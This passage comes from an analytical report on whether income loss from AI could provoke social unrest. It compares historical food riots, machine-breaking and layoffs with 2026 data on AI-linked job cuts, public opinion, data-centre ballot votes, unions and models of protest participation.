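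That effect is hard to isolate, because Congress paid the same supplement in every state at once. The cuts are more informative. The $600 supplement ended in late July 2020, and millions of households lost a large part of their income in a week. A presidential order soon restored about half of it for up to six weeks. In the summer of 2021, about half the states ended the remaining federal supplement early. Neither cut led to large protests, and in several states unemployed people sued instead. This lack of unrest does not fit the European pattern of unrest after spending cuts, or the 1935 riot over relief in Merthyr Tydfil. But employers were hiring again by then, and Congress had always described the payments as temporary.

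The US layoffs of April 2020 are a poor guide to whether AI layoffs would cause unrest. About 78% of the unemployed that month said their layoff was temporary, and most of them expected to get their old job back. People also had good reason to avoid crowds, and many states had banned gatherings. Almost everyone blamed the virus for the job losses, even if they disagreed about the lockdowns. Employers had usually lost money too. A worker replaced by AI has no old job to wait for and may see the firm's profits rise.

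## Reactions to AI in 2025 and 2026

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few have lost their own to it. So far, people are mainly reacting to job losses they expect, and some of the strongest reactions have little to do with work.

### Jobs, pay and layoffs in the United States

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier.

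AI is not the obvious cause of any of this. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the slowdown in hiring to interest rates and inflation. Spending on AI also creates work, at least for now. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs that employers had blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. But a laid-off copywriter cannot easily become an electrician, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

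The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons employers give for the job cuts they announce. Between January and October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts, about 20% of the total, as Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Only "economic conditions" was cited for more cuts, with 130,531. In October, employers cited AI for just 1,265.

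The cuts that American employers blamed on AI averaged about 12,000 a month, less than 1% of the roughly 1.6 million people they lay off each month. The true share could be higher, because many employers never announce their layoffs or give a reason, or lower, because some chief executives may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. *AI & Jobs*, by TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and work, argues that many firms were correcting their over-hiring during the pandemic and blamed AI. The stated reason matters for forecasting unrest even when it is false, because workers who hear that AI took their jobs may well believe it.

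Goldman's economists wrote in November that the year had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but that the layoff rate had stayed historically low. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the economists expect another year of little hiring or firing before AI starts to displace more people. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition.

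This forecast expects a delay because of the pattern in past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows the same pattern, many of the losses will come together, when other jobs are hardest to find. Incomes would then fall much faster than the slow spread of the technology suggests. But four recessions are a small sample. Goldman also does not forecast a recession for 2027, so another year without large job losses would be little evidence for or against its forecast.

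Sceptics think AI may never cause widespread job losses. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that as AI takes over the core of a job, the work of checking and supervising grows. The political writer Richard Hanania lists reasons a manager might keep staff whom AI could replace, such as having people to boss around or to share the blame when something goes wrong. These reasons may explain why firms have kept people on while business is good, but a manager under pressure to save money might find them harder to act on.

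Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment is far below that, though the period he gave runs until 2030.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could hide a loss among the people whose work AI does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a loss in the records of ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They split occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

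They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

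A second comparison, using firms with records back to 2018, sets the most exposed fifth of occupations against the least exposed:

| Age of workers | Difference in employment growth, in percentage points | After allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
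| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the youngest group's figures are distinguishable from zero, and the −9.1 figure is only just so. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Employment has grown faster among young home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, than among older ones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

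Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Controlling for education halves it, which could mean that AI replaces what people learn at college, or that graduates have had other problems since the pandemic. The exposed jobs also boomed in 2020. They gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs and then lost about 30, so the end of that boom explains a little under half of the fall. The most serious doubt comes from the Census Bureau's national survey, which shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs, so its payroll figures probably exaggerate the national gap.

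Several other studies have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records up to 2024 and ruled out that chatbots had changed average earnings or hours by more than about 2%. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived. Both used data from before the most capable AI agents existed. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the spread of remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and reduced junior hiring, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in their payroll data.

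TechEquity read 28 of the studies that journalists cite most. Thirteen found that AI is displacing or will displace many workers, thirteen found the effect unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for the losses. More than half of the first thirteen relied on an AI model's ratings of which tasks AI could do. Brynjolfsson's main ranking also uses such ratings, but he and his colleagues got similar results with five other measures.

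There is good evidence that large American firms have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, and fair evidence that AI is part of the reason. There is little evidence that AI has reduced employment overall.

A graduate who never gets a first job has no workmates to organise with and no employer to strike against, and cannot tell which rejections were due to AI. Nearly everyone in the earlier cases, including the croppers of Yorkshire and the Russian workers of the 1990s, knew what they had lost and who had employed them. Older workers today are more likely to know whether they lost their jobs because of AI, and their losses may last longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over have been hit hardest, with job searches taking about five weeks longer.

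### What people expect from AI

The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs available rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among the youngest adults, born between 1997 and 2008, it was 81%. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost the same answers.

People worry much less about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year before. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found a similar pattern in Britain, where 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment but 55% of workers were not worried about losing their own job to it. If Hirschman was right about how people react to a neighbour's layoff, that 55% may fall, but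 so far few people have had a neighbour laid off because of AI.

In late April 2026, 22% of the British survey's representative sample of 2,000 people aged 16 and over said that AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Among a separate sample of 1,000 university students, 34% said so. These answers are predictions about how other people would behave, so they do not show how many respondents would take part. Respondents may also have interpreted "civil unrest" differently, as anything from a rowdy march to an uprising.

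In the same survey, 65% of the public said the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, has given people who expect investors and large companies to gain most a prominent example. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article in the left-wing American magazine In These Times, sets that valuation beside three economic scenarios the company had published two months earlier. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers would be out of a job by 2030, and labour's share of national income would fall from 60% to 45%. Speakers at a rally could easily quote these figures, although they come from a scenario and not a forecast.

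Beliefs about who wins and loses from AI are also associated with particular political demands. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, wages, hiring and the quality of goods, for a study first circulated as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They sorted respondents statistically by their pattern of answers, and *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes the four types they found. Complementers think AI will help workers, substituters think it will replace them, sceptics doubt it will do much, and the rest are unsure. Substituters were more likely to want taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Immigration has no direct connection with AI, but the demand to limit it fits Nicole Wu's finding that American workers in easily automated jobs blamed immigrants and trade.

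Beliefs about AI already followed party lines in that survey, which dates from November 2023, when most people had barely used a chatbot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled Americans in February 2026 and was struck by how little the parties differed in their concern about AI. Both findings could be true, since Republicans and Democrats may want more regulation about equally but disagree about whom AI will hurt. In the 2023 survey by Magistro and her colleagues, retraining was by far the most popular response to AI job losses across party lines, according to Northeastern University.

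Hostility to AI may not lead to political action. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) quotes polling in which AI ranked 29th among the issues that matter to Americans, and points out that ten years of hostility to social media produced no meaningful political action. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both articles draw on work by the pollster David Shor, and their findings are compatible if guns, climate change and abortion all ranked below 29th.

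In late 2024, an experiment reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of three petitions about AI and automation, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so when they could click through to the petition website at the end of the survey. Just over a third of those signed the pessimistic petition, so only about 1% of participants signed a public complaint about AI.

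Some of that drop occurred because people had to visit another website. But the researchers had also shown some people a short political statement first. A gloomy statement raised the share who wanted the government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but overall the statements made people less willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had said so little about AI. The experiment preceded most of the local fights over data centres, in which people did act.

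### Votes against data centres

Companies run AI models in data centres, large warehouses of computers that use a lot of electricity and often need water for cooling. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, so whether a majority is opposed depends on the question.

In the November 2026 elections, J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures involving data centres, of which 40 went against development. The results are so one-sided partly because opponents tend to force a vote where they expect to win. Even so, this use of the ballot is the clearest case of large numbers of people acting against AI. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the firm, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost", but added that earlier attempts to slow it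 had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

Most of the stated grievances are about living costs and the local environment. Of the people who opposed a data centre, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Garekar (2026) writes in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that electricity bills have risen by up to 267% over five years in some areas. Such an increase is similar to the food-price shocks discussed in earlier sections because it reaches every household in a district at about the same time.

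The votes may also have been partly a protest over jobs. Garekar connects anger over AI layoffs with the signs that residents near Philadelphia have put up against data centres, and Cameron writes that fears about employment are part of the opposition. The Quinnipiac poll can't show how many opponents were worried about jobs, because it offered them only electricity, water and noise as reasons. Supporters could choose job creation as a reason, and 77% did, although a finished data centre employs few people.

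Opponents of a data centre also have practical advantages over people who fear for their jobs. A data centre has a fixed location and usually needs permission from a local council, and a vote can stop it. No local vote can decide whether a company in another state stops hiring junior programmers. French crowds once blocked barges taking local grain to Paris, and a town that objects to supplying power and water for distant customers has a similar complaint.

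### Attacks in the spring of 2026

On 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. Neither he nor his son was hurt. Gibson had recently backed a data centre that many of his constituents opposed, and the attacker left a note on the doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, says the note was the only immediate sign of a motive. It does not show whether the attacker was angry about electricity, water, jobs or something else.

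Less than a week later, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, as he tried to break into the company's headquarters. He was carrying a document that listed AI leaders to kill and described AI as a threat to humanity. The fear that advanced AI could wipe out or permanently disempower people is known as fear of existential risk. Unemployment benefits and cheaper electricity don't address it.

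In June the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a sporting event at the White House with explosive drones. According to a court document, one suspect had been in touch with a religious, anti-government group whose complaints included data centres "taking up all the water in communities". The link to AI is weak because the target had nothing to do with data centres and the group had other grievances.

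| Incident | Known motive | Link to lost jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at Ron Gibson's house | Opposition to data centres, from a note | None stated |
| Petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home | AI's threat to humanity, from the suspect's document | None known |
| Drone plot against a White House event | Mixed; one suspect's contacts complained about water | None known |

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, writes that anti-technology violence is accelerating. Three incidents in about ten weeks are alarming but too few to establish a trend. They also differ from the food riots and the Swing riots, in which crowds acted openly and often with their neighbours' approval. An attack by one person is weak evidence of how many others share the grievance, and in Indianapolis the many other opponents of the data centre used peaceful means.

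### Strikes, contracts and refusing to use AI

Workers angry about AI's effect on their jobs have mostly acted through unions. Video-game performers in the United States struck for almost a year, until July 2025, mainly to control how studios could use AI to copy their voices and movements. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants employers to disclose how they use AI and to guarantee that it will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. National Nurses United, with more than 225,000 members, insists that the union approve any technology affecting patients before it is introduced.

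Some worker resistance to AI has succeeded. The Communications Workers of America has won contract terms on AI, including openness about automated surveillance. Journalists at the news website Politico took their employer to arbitration and forced it to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had produced error-filled reports that no editor had reviewed, so the dispute was about the quality of the work as well as jobs. *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (Merchant, 2026) reports that union leaders in California spent the summer pressing for bills to protect workers from surveillance and exploitation.

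These people still have jobs and are defending established terms, as Charles Tilly would have predicted. Garekar notes that unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce now at risk. The young people whom firms did not hire are outside the bargaining unit.

Other workers resist on their own. Merchant describes data from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, showing that office workers have become steadily more negative about AI. He thinks AI has so far made many workers miserable without replacing them. Gallup found that 31% of Generation Z were angry about AI in 2026, up nine percentage points from a year earlier.

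Headlines have gone further and reported that workers are sabotaging AI. The best-known figure comes from a 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 31% of employees said they were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The survey's examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, which is much milder than the frame-breaking by Nottinghamshire knitters in 1811. Some of these workers may have found the tools unhelpful, and Writer has an interest in telling employers that staff resistance is a problem they need to manage. The figure is reasonable evidence of reluctance, but provides almost no evidence of how many people have deliberately damaged anything.

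### Drivers and court rulings in China

Some displacement has been easier to see in China. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) took so much business in Wuhan that taxi drivers lost their work, according to IANS' *AI Job Losses in China* (2026), a news agency's summary of a *Guardian* report. The drivers got their work back when the operator withdrew the fleet for investigation after some robotaxis stalled and caused traffic jams. Two years earlier, a Wuhan taxi company had petitioned the authorities to limit the robotaxis, but drivers still lost work.

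The drivers are vulnerable because many Chinese people turn to driving when other work disappears. Workers took up ride-hailing after the slumps in property and private education. One think tank expects 320 million people, about 44% of the workforce, to be in flexible employment in 2026, up from 160 million in 2019. English handloom weavers were similarly vulnerable because people had crowded into their trade before the power loom arrived.

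Office workers have had more help from the law. Courts have recently awarded compensation to employees whose firms replaced them with AI. In a Beijing case that officials publicised in December 2025, arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable change that would allow it to end the contract. Such a ruling holds the employer responsible for the loss and gives the worker a way to seek compensation without protesting. The government could also order companies to meet hiring quotas, but according to the *Guardian* report, such protections may come too late to save the jobs people are losing now.

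A taxi driver cannot make such a claim against a robotaxi company, because it never employed him. Most people in flexible work are in a similar position, since they can lose their income without being dismissed.

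## Speed, visible beneficiaries and legitimacy compared across the cases

The cases below are roughly in date order. A question mark follows any entry based on thin evidence or a single historian's judgement.

| Case | Speed of loss | Share hit | Concentration of losers | Visible beneficiary | Accepted as legitimate | Relief | Reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English food riots, 1740–1801 | Weeks or months | Most bread buyers | High, at markets | Dealers, millers, farmers | No | Varied by county | Price-setting, seizures | Many local concessions |
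| Flour War, 1775 | Months | Most bread buyers | High, at markets | Dealers, bakers, supposed plotters | No | Little (?) | Price-setting, blocked convoys | Troops restored order |
| French peasants, 1789 | Months | Most villagers (?) | High, in villages | Landlords | No (?) | Little (?) | Attacks on castles | End of feudal dues |
| Luddites, 1811–12 | Months (?) | A few trades | High | Employers | No | Little (?) | Machine-breaking | Hangings, then recovery |
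| Swing riots, 1830–31 | One winter for each worker | Farm labourers | High, in villages | Farmers | No (?) | Poor relief, often resented | Machine-breaking, arson | Machines delayed |
| Handloom weavers, 1806–1830s | Decades | One large trade | Fairly high | Mill owners (?) | No (?) | Little | Petitions, reform movement; riots in 1826 | Little help |
| Marienthal, 1929–32 | Months | Three-quarters of families | Very high | None nearby | Mixed (?) | About a quarter of wages | Withdrawal | No revolt |
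| Germany, 1930–33 | Two or three years | A large minority | Mixed | Disputed | No (?) | Shrinking | Votes for extreme parties | Nazis took power |
| Bengal, 1943 | Months | Rural labourers, fishermen | Mixed | Grain hoarders | No (?) | Mostly in Calcutta | Marches, looting, then starvation | Millions dead |
| Russian unpaid wages, 1990s | Months, repeatedly | Most workers | High, at workplaces | Disputed | No | Little | Few strikes; miners' blockades | Talks with miners |
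| Albania, 1997 | Weeks | About two-thirds | Nationwide | Scheme operators, government | No | None (?) | Looting of army depots | State lost control |
| East Germany after 1990 | A few years | A large minority | Mixed | Western firms, privatisation agency | Disputed | High | Some protests, changed votes | Lasting distrust |
| Chinese state firms, 1998–2003 | Sudden at each plant | About 28 million workers | High | Managers, where corrupt | No, where corrupt (?) | Basic allowance | Many small protests | Part payment, some arrests |
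| World food prices, 2007–11 | Months | Most city dwellers | High, in cities | Varied (?) | Varied (?) | Subsidies in some countries | Riots, uprisings | Some governments fell |
| Robots, 1990s–2016 | Decades | A small minority | Industrial districts | Few people noticed one | Mostly yes (?) | Varied | Changed votes | Gains for the right |
| Yellow Vests, 2018 | Months | Most drivers | Scattered, but linked online | The rich, through a tax cut | No | None at first | Blockades, riots | €17 billion in concessions |
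| US layoffs, April 2020 | One month | About one worker in seven | Scattered | Few | Mostly yes | Often above past pay | No mass protest over jobs | Rehiring |
| Sri Lanka, 2022 | Months | Nearly everyone | High, in Colombo | Ruling family | No | Little | Mass protests | President fled |

Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to assess, because most of the evidence comes from people who were already protesting. Petitions sent before the riots, such as those from the English poor and the Yorkshire croppers, are better evidence.

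The table probably includes too few quiet cases, since a shortage without a riot leaves few records and attracts few historians. The features also tend to occur together. When food prices jump, the loss is usually fast, it reaches nearly everyone, and the sellers are close by, so we cannot tell which of these mattered if a riot follows. Even if each of the six features from speed to relief could only be high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the 18 cases cover only a few of them. The best comparisons are therefore between groups in the same country, or between the same people at different times.

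### Speed and reach

The handloom weavers are the best test of whether the speed of income loss matters, because they lost income slowly and then quickly. They mostly petitioned Parliament while their pay fell gradually, and broke power looms when the slump of 1826 suddenly left many of them without work. But their losses were also larger by then, so speed may not fully explain the change. Farm labourers had also lived with threshing machines for years before the Swing riots, which followed two bad harvests and news of revolutions abroad.

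A fast loss of income is not enough to cause a revolt. Marienthal in 1929 and 1930 and the United States in April 2020 both lost jobs very quickly, but neither had mass protests over jobs.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to unrest. The French fuel tax cost drivers far less than the families of Marienthal lost, but it reached most drivers on the same day, and the government could cancel it. The 1935 cut in British unemployment relief, which set off the riot in Merthyr Tydfil, also reached many people at once, and the government could reverse it. Layoffs usually arrive firm by firm, and an employer with no orders cannot easily reverse them.

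### Somebody to blame

Russia and China both had many unpaid workers in the 1990s. In Russia, unpaid wages affected about 70% of the workforce at the peak, according to Javeline, but protest was limited. Chinese workers protested at plants where they thought the director had enriched himself at their expense. The comparison is imperfect because Feng Chen studied Chinese plants where workers had protested, and Chinese officials often paid people who blocked a road.

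Better evidence comes from within Russia. Javeline (2003), in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action*, found that people who could name a culprit protested more than others with the same grievance, and that organisers had more effect on people who had no specific culprit in mind. Confusion about who is responsible may therefore only delay a protest until somebody offers a convincing answer.

People may blame the wrong group for their hardship. South African crowds attacked immigrants during the price rises of 2008, and American workers whose jobs were easy to automate were more hostile to immigration and trade. To act on their anger, people also have to be able to reach those they blame. Parisians in 1725 blamed the king's advisers for high bread prices but mostly only talked, while an English crowd could confront the miller and get a lower price within days.

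### Broken duties

Turgot's edict of 1774 legalized free trade in grain, but the crowds of 1775 still treated it as a wrong, which shows that legalizing a practice does not make people accept it as legitimate. Crowds had also rioted under the old rules, so nobody can say how many of the riots the edict caused.

Unpaid wages in Russia are the main evidence against forecasting unrest from legitimacy alone. Employers clearly broke their duty to pay, yet most workers did not strike. A breach seems to matter most when people also know who committed it. Most Americans who lost their jobs in the spring of 2020 blamed a virus, and they did not protest in huge numbers over jobs. The George Floyd protests soon afterwards show that Americans were able to protest on that scale at the time. Generous benefits and the hope of returning to work also help explain why they did not do so over jobs.

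### Relief and other work

Relief under the English Poor Law probably made food riots less likely to start, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Relief was meager in Marienthal and generous in East Germany, and people revolted in neither place. Withdrawing relief has the clearest effect, increasing unrest in Merthyr Tydfil and during Europe's years of deep spending cuts, though little unrest followed the end of the American supplements in 2020 and 2021.

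The availability of other jobs may reduce anger without preventing unrest. The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker in parishes near manufacturing centres, but those parishes had about as many riots overall as parishes farther away. American employers were hiring when the unemployment supplements ended in 2021, whereas the handloom weavers had few other jobs to move to.

### How anger becomes a crowd

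Passarelli and Tabellini (2017), in *Emotions and Political Unrest*, built a mathematical model in which people protest because they feel unfairly treated, and not because they expect to win. Each person first works out what a fair government would do. They try to weigh everyone's welfare, but they give their own group too much weight, so rich and poor arrive at different answers. Their anger then depends on how far their actual welfare V falls short of the welfare R that they think a fair policy would give them:

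a = (ω / 2) × (R − V)²

Here ω is how strongly the group reacts to a shortfall. A shortfall twice as large causes four times as much anger. If V is at least as high as R, there is no anger, however poor the person is.

People join a protest if the satisfaction of showing their anger outweighs the cost, such as lost time or the risk of arrest. The satisfaction grows with the number of others from their group who take part. The share of the group that joins works out as

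p = (σ − μ) / (2σ − λa)

where λ is the group's share of the population, μ is the average cost of protesting and σ measures how much that cost varies between people. With invented values of 1 for σ and 0.8 for μ, participation changes as follows:

| Anger (a) | Group is half the population | Group is a tenth of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% |

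In the larger group, each equal rise in anger brings more people into the protest than the last, because each person who joins makes joining more worthwhile for others. This hardly happens in the smaller group. A forecaster could therefore see anger grow for some time with little effect and then be surprised by a large protest.

Passarelli and Tabellini also conclude that similar people are easier to mobilise, but their formula supports this only in part. When fewer than half the group take part, more variation in people's reluctance to join raises participation, because more people then need little persuading. If σ, which measures this variation, is 1.2 instead of 1, participation by the larger group at an anger level of 2 rises from 20% to 29%.

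Their most useful idea for lost incomes is the resignation effect. When people see that the government has fewer options, they think they are fairly owed less, and a loss that would once have angered them no longer does. This fits Marienthal, where nobody could easily have reopened the factory. Passarelli and Tabellini tested the idea on unrest in 19 rich countries from 1975 to 2008. Cutting the budget deficit by 1% of national income was associated with 20% to 30% more unrest, but there was no clear link where public debt was above 90% of national income. This is a correlation, and the contrast between high and low debt is less consistent when they set the dividing line between 80% and 89%.

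The model leaves out union leaders and other organisers, who mattered in many of the cases. It also gives little weight to hope of success, although English food rioters often got what they asked for.

### Seeing other people's wealth

Field experiments have tested whether seeing inequality changes what people do. Sands (2017), in *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution*, placed actors dressed as either poor or well-off on pavements in wealthy parts of Boston. A petitioner nearby asked passers-by to support a tax on incomes above $1 million. The share who signed was about 11% when the actor looked well-off and 4.4 percentage points lower when he looked poor. The actor's appearance made no clear difference to support for a second petition, about plastic bags.

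Melissa Sands had predicted the opposite result before she collected the data, and the 4.4-point difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Some experiments are just too noisy to tell us much of anything* (2018) that her data were consistent with no effect at all. *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous* (Côté, House and Willer, 2015) had seemed to support her finding, but an attempt to replicate it failed in 2024. The Boston experiment is therefore weak evidence. It also concerns how the rich react to the poor, while a forecast about AI depends on how people who lose income react to people who gain.

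Sands and Daniel de Kadt tested something closer to this in Soweto, South Africa. They asked passers-by in low-income neighbourhoods to sign a petition either for taxing the wealthy or about nuclear power, sometimes with a BMW parked nearby. UC Merced's *Political Scientists Study Effects of Affluence in Newest Nature Publication* (2020) reports that the car made people 11 percentage points more likely to sign the tax petition, after allowing for its effect on the nuclear power petition. According to Nature Asia, the car also made people less willing to engage with petitions at all, so the share who signed the tax petition may have risen by much less than 11 points.

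In an online experiment, Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic (2025, *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*) put 1,440 people into groups of 24. In each group, nine people started with about 200 points and fifteen with about 20. Everyone could see the scores of eight others and voted on a tax, whose proceeds the whole group shared equally. A 100% tax would have given each person about 88 points, but a poor participant who saw only other poor participants had little sign of how much there was to share.

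Groups in which rich and poor participants saw only people like themselves chose the lowest taxes. The poor ended up poorest in these groups, but they were satisfied. When the poor saw mostly rich people, many voted for a 100% tax, and the poor in these groups were the least satisfied even though they ended up better off. Marienthal resembles the first kind of group because almost everyone in the village was poor. But the experiment's participants were strangers who played for points and could only vote, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have rioted.

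Wealth also has to seem undeserved for people to demand a share of it. *Politics of Envy?* argues that support for redistribution depends mostly on whether people think the rich earned their money, and much less on envy. *'the Economy Is Rigged'* (Culpepper, Shandler and colleagues, 2025) found in a six-country experiment that stories about a rigged economy could raise support for redistribution, but not in the United States. Americans may therefore not demand a share of the gains from AI even if they see clearly who receives them.

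### How AI job losses compare

| Feature | AI job losses by late 2026 | Effect on the risk of unrest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, mainly through less hiring | Lowers it for now | Fair |
| Share hit | Small | Lowers it | High |
| Concentration | Scattered across jobs and places | Lowers it | Fair |
| Visible beneficiary | Well-known firms, owners and data centres | Raises it | Fair |
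| Legitimacy | Many people expect an unfair division of the gains | Raises it | Low |
| Relief | Depends on country and type of work | Unclear | Low |
| Other work | Still available to most people | Lowers it | Fair |

The first two entries could both change if employers keep staff until the next recession and then replace many of them with AI. The income loss would then be fast instead of slow and would reach far more people, though the layoffs would still be spread over months and thousands of firms. A large benefit cut in the same recession would fit the pattern of past unrest better than the layoffs would.

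Joachim Voth, one of the economists who studied the threshing machines, thinks people need strong common interests, at the same time and in the same place, before they can organise (Wyler 2026, *What history can teach us about AI backlash*). The labourers of 1830 had the same skills and often the same employers. Voth sees little in common between an office worker at an insurance company and a programmer who can retrain. In Passarelli and Tabellini's terms, the losers from AI would be many small groups, each too small for protest by some members to draw in others.

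*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues the opposite, that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Surveys give this some support. Passarelli and Tabellini found that people who attend demonstrations tend to be educated, under 50, and either students or in the labour force. They also tend to have low incomes and be dissatisfied with the government, so an unemployed graduate would fit the description well. But skilled people also have the best chance of finding other work, and those who leave a shrinking occupation have less reason to fight for it.

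Social media could partly replace the marketplace, where people with the same grievance used to meet. The Yellow Vests were scattered across France and organised through Facebook, although they also needed roundabouts where they could gather and stop traffic. Social media can make people who lose income to AI feel like one large group, and can show them every day how wealthy the winners are. But it may also divide them, because two people who lost the same kind of job can read different accounts of who was responsible. Online contact probably makes scattered workers easier to mobilise than they used to be, but there is little direct evidence from people who have lost their jobs.

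The beneficiaries of AI are easier to identify than those in most of the earlier cases. The leading firms and their owners are famous, and data centres are easy to locate. Executives have also publicly predicted large job losses, which the grain dealers of 1766 had no reason to do. Organisers can quote these predictions when telling people whom to blame. But the beneficiaries are hard for protesters to pressure. The employer decides on layoffs and can blame its competitors, while the AI developer may be in another country. A crowd can delay a data centre's construction, but that will not restore anyone's job. This may be one reason why opposition to data centres has mostly been about electricity and water, which local councils can act on.

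Legitimacy is harder to judge. Most of the British public expect wealthy investors and large companies to gain most from AI, but surveys have found that most workers view new technology favourably. AI could also strengthen or weaken the resignation effect. Executives who describe job losses as inevitable may persuade people to expect less. But if AI makes a country much richer, its government can afford more compensation, and people who know that will probably feel entitled to more. The same loss of income could then cause more anger than it did in Marienthal.

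Relief will depend on decisions that governments have not yet made. Employees who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment benefits, but freelancers, and graduates who have never had a job, often cannot. Even replacing all lost pay might not satisfy everyone, because most of the workers Jacobs surveyed valued their jobs for more than the money.

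## Forecasting unrest from AI-driven income loss

A forecast of unrest over AI is unlikely to be more accurate than forecasts of unrest in general, which are only moderately accurate. In *Forecasting Social Unrest*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021) trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a country would have unrest in the following year. They used data from 125 countries between 1996 and 2020, with more than 340 indicators of each country's economy, society and politics.

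The model's balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of the share of years with unrest that the model flagged and the share of quiet years that it left unflagged. Tossing a coin would score 50%, and so would always predicting calm, because that would get every quiet year right and every year of unrest wrong.

The unrest data come from other IMF economists, who counted articles about protests, riots and similar events in leading English-language newspapers and treated a sudden jump in a country's coverage as an episode of unrest. This method misses unrest that foreign editors ignore, and it can miss protest in a country where protest is constant. It also counts all unrest together, whatever the cause.

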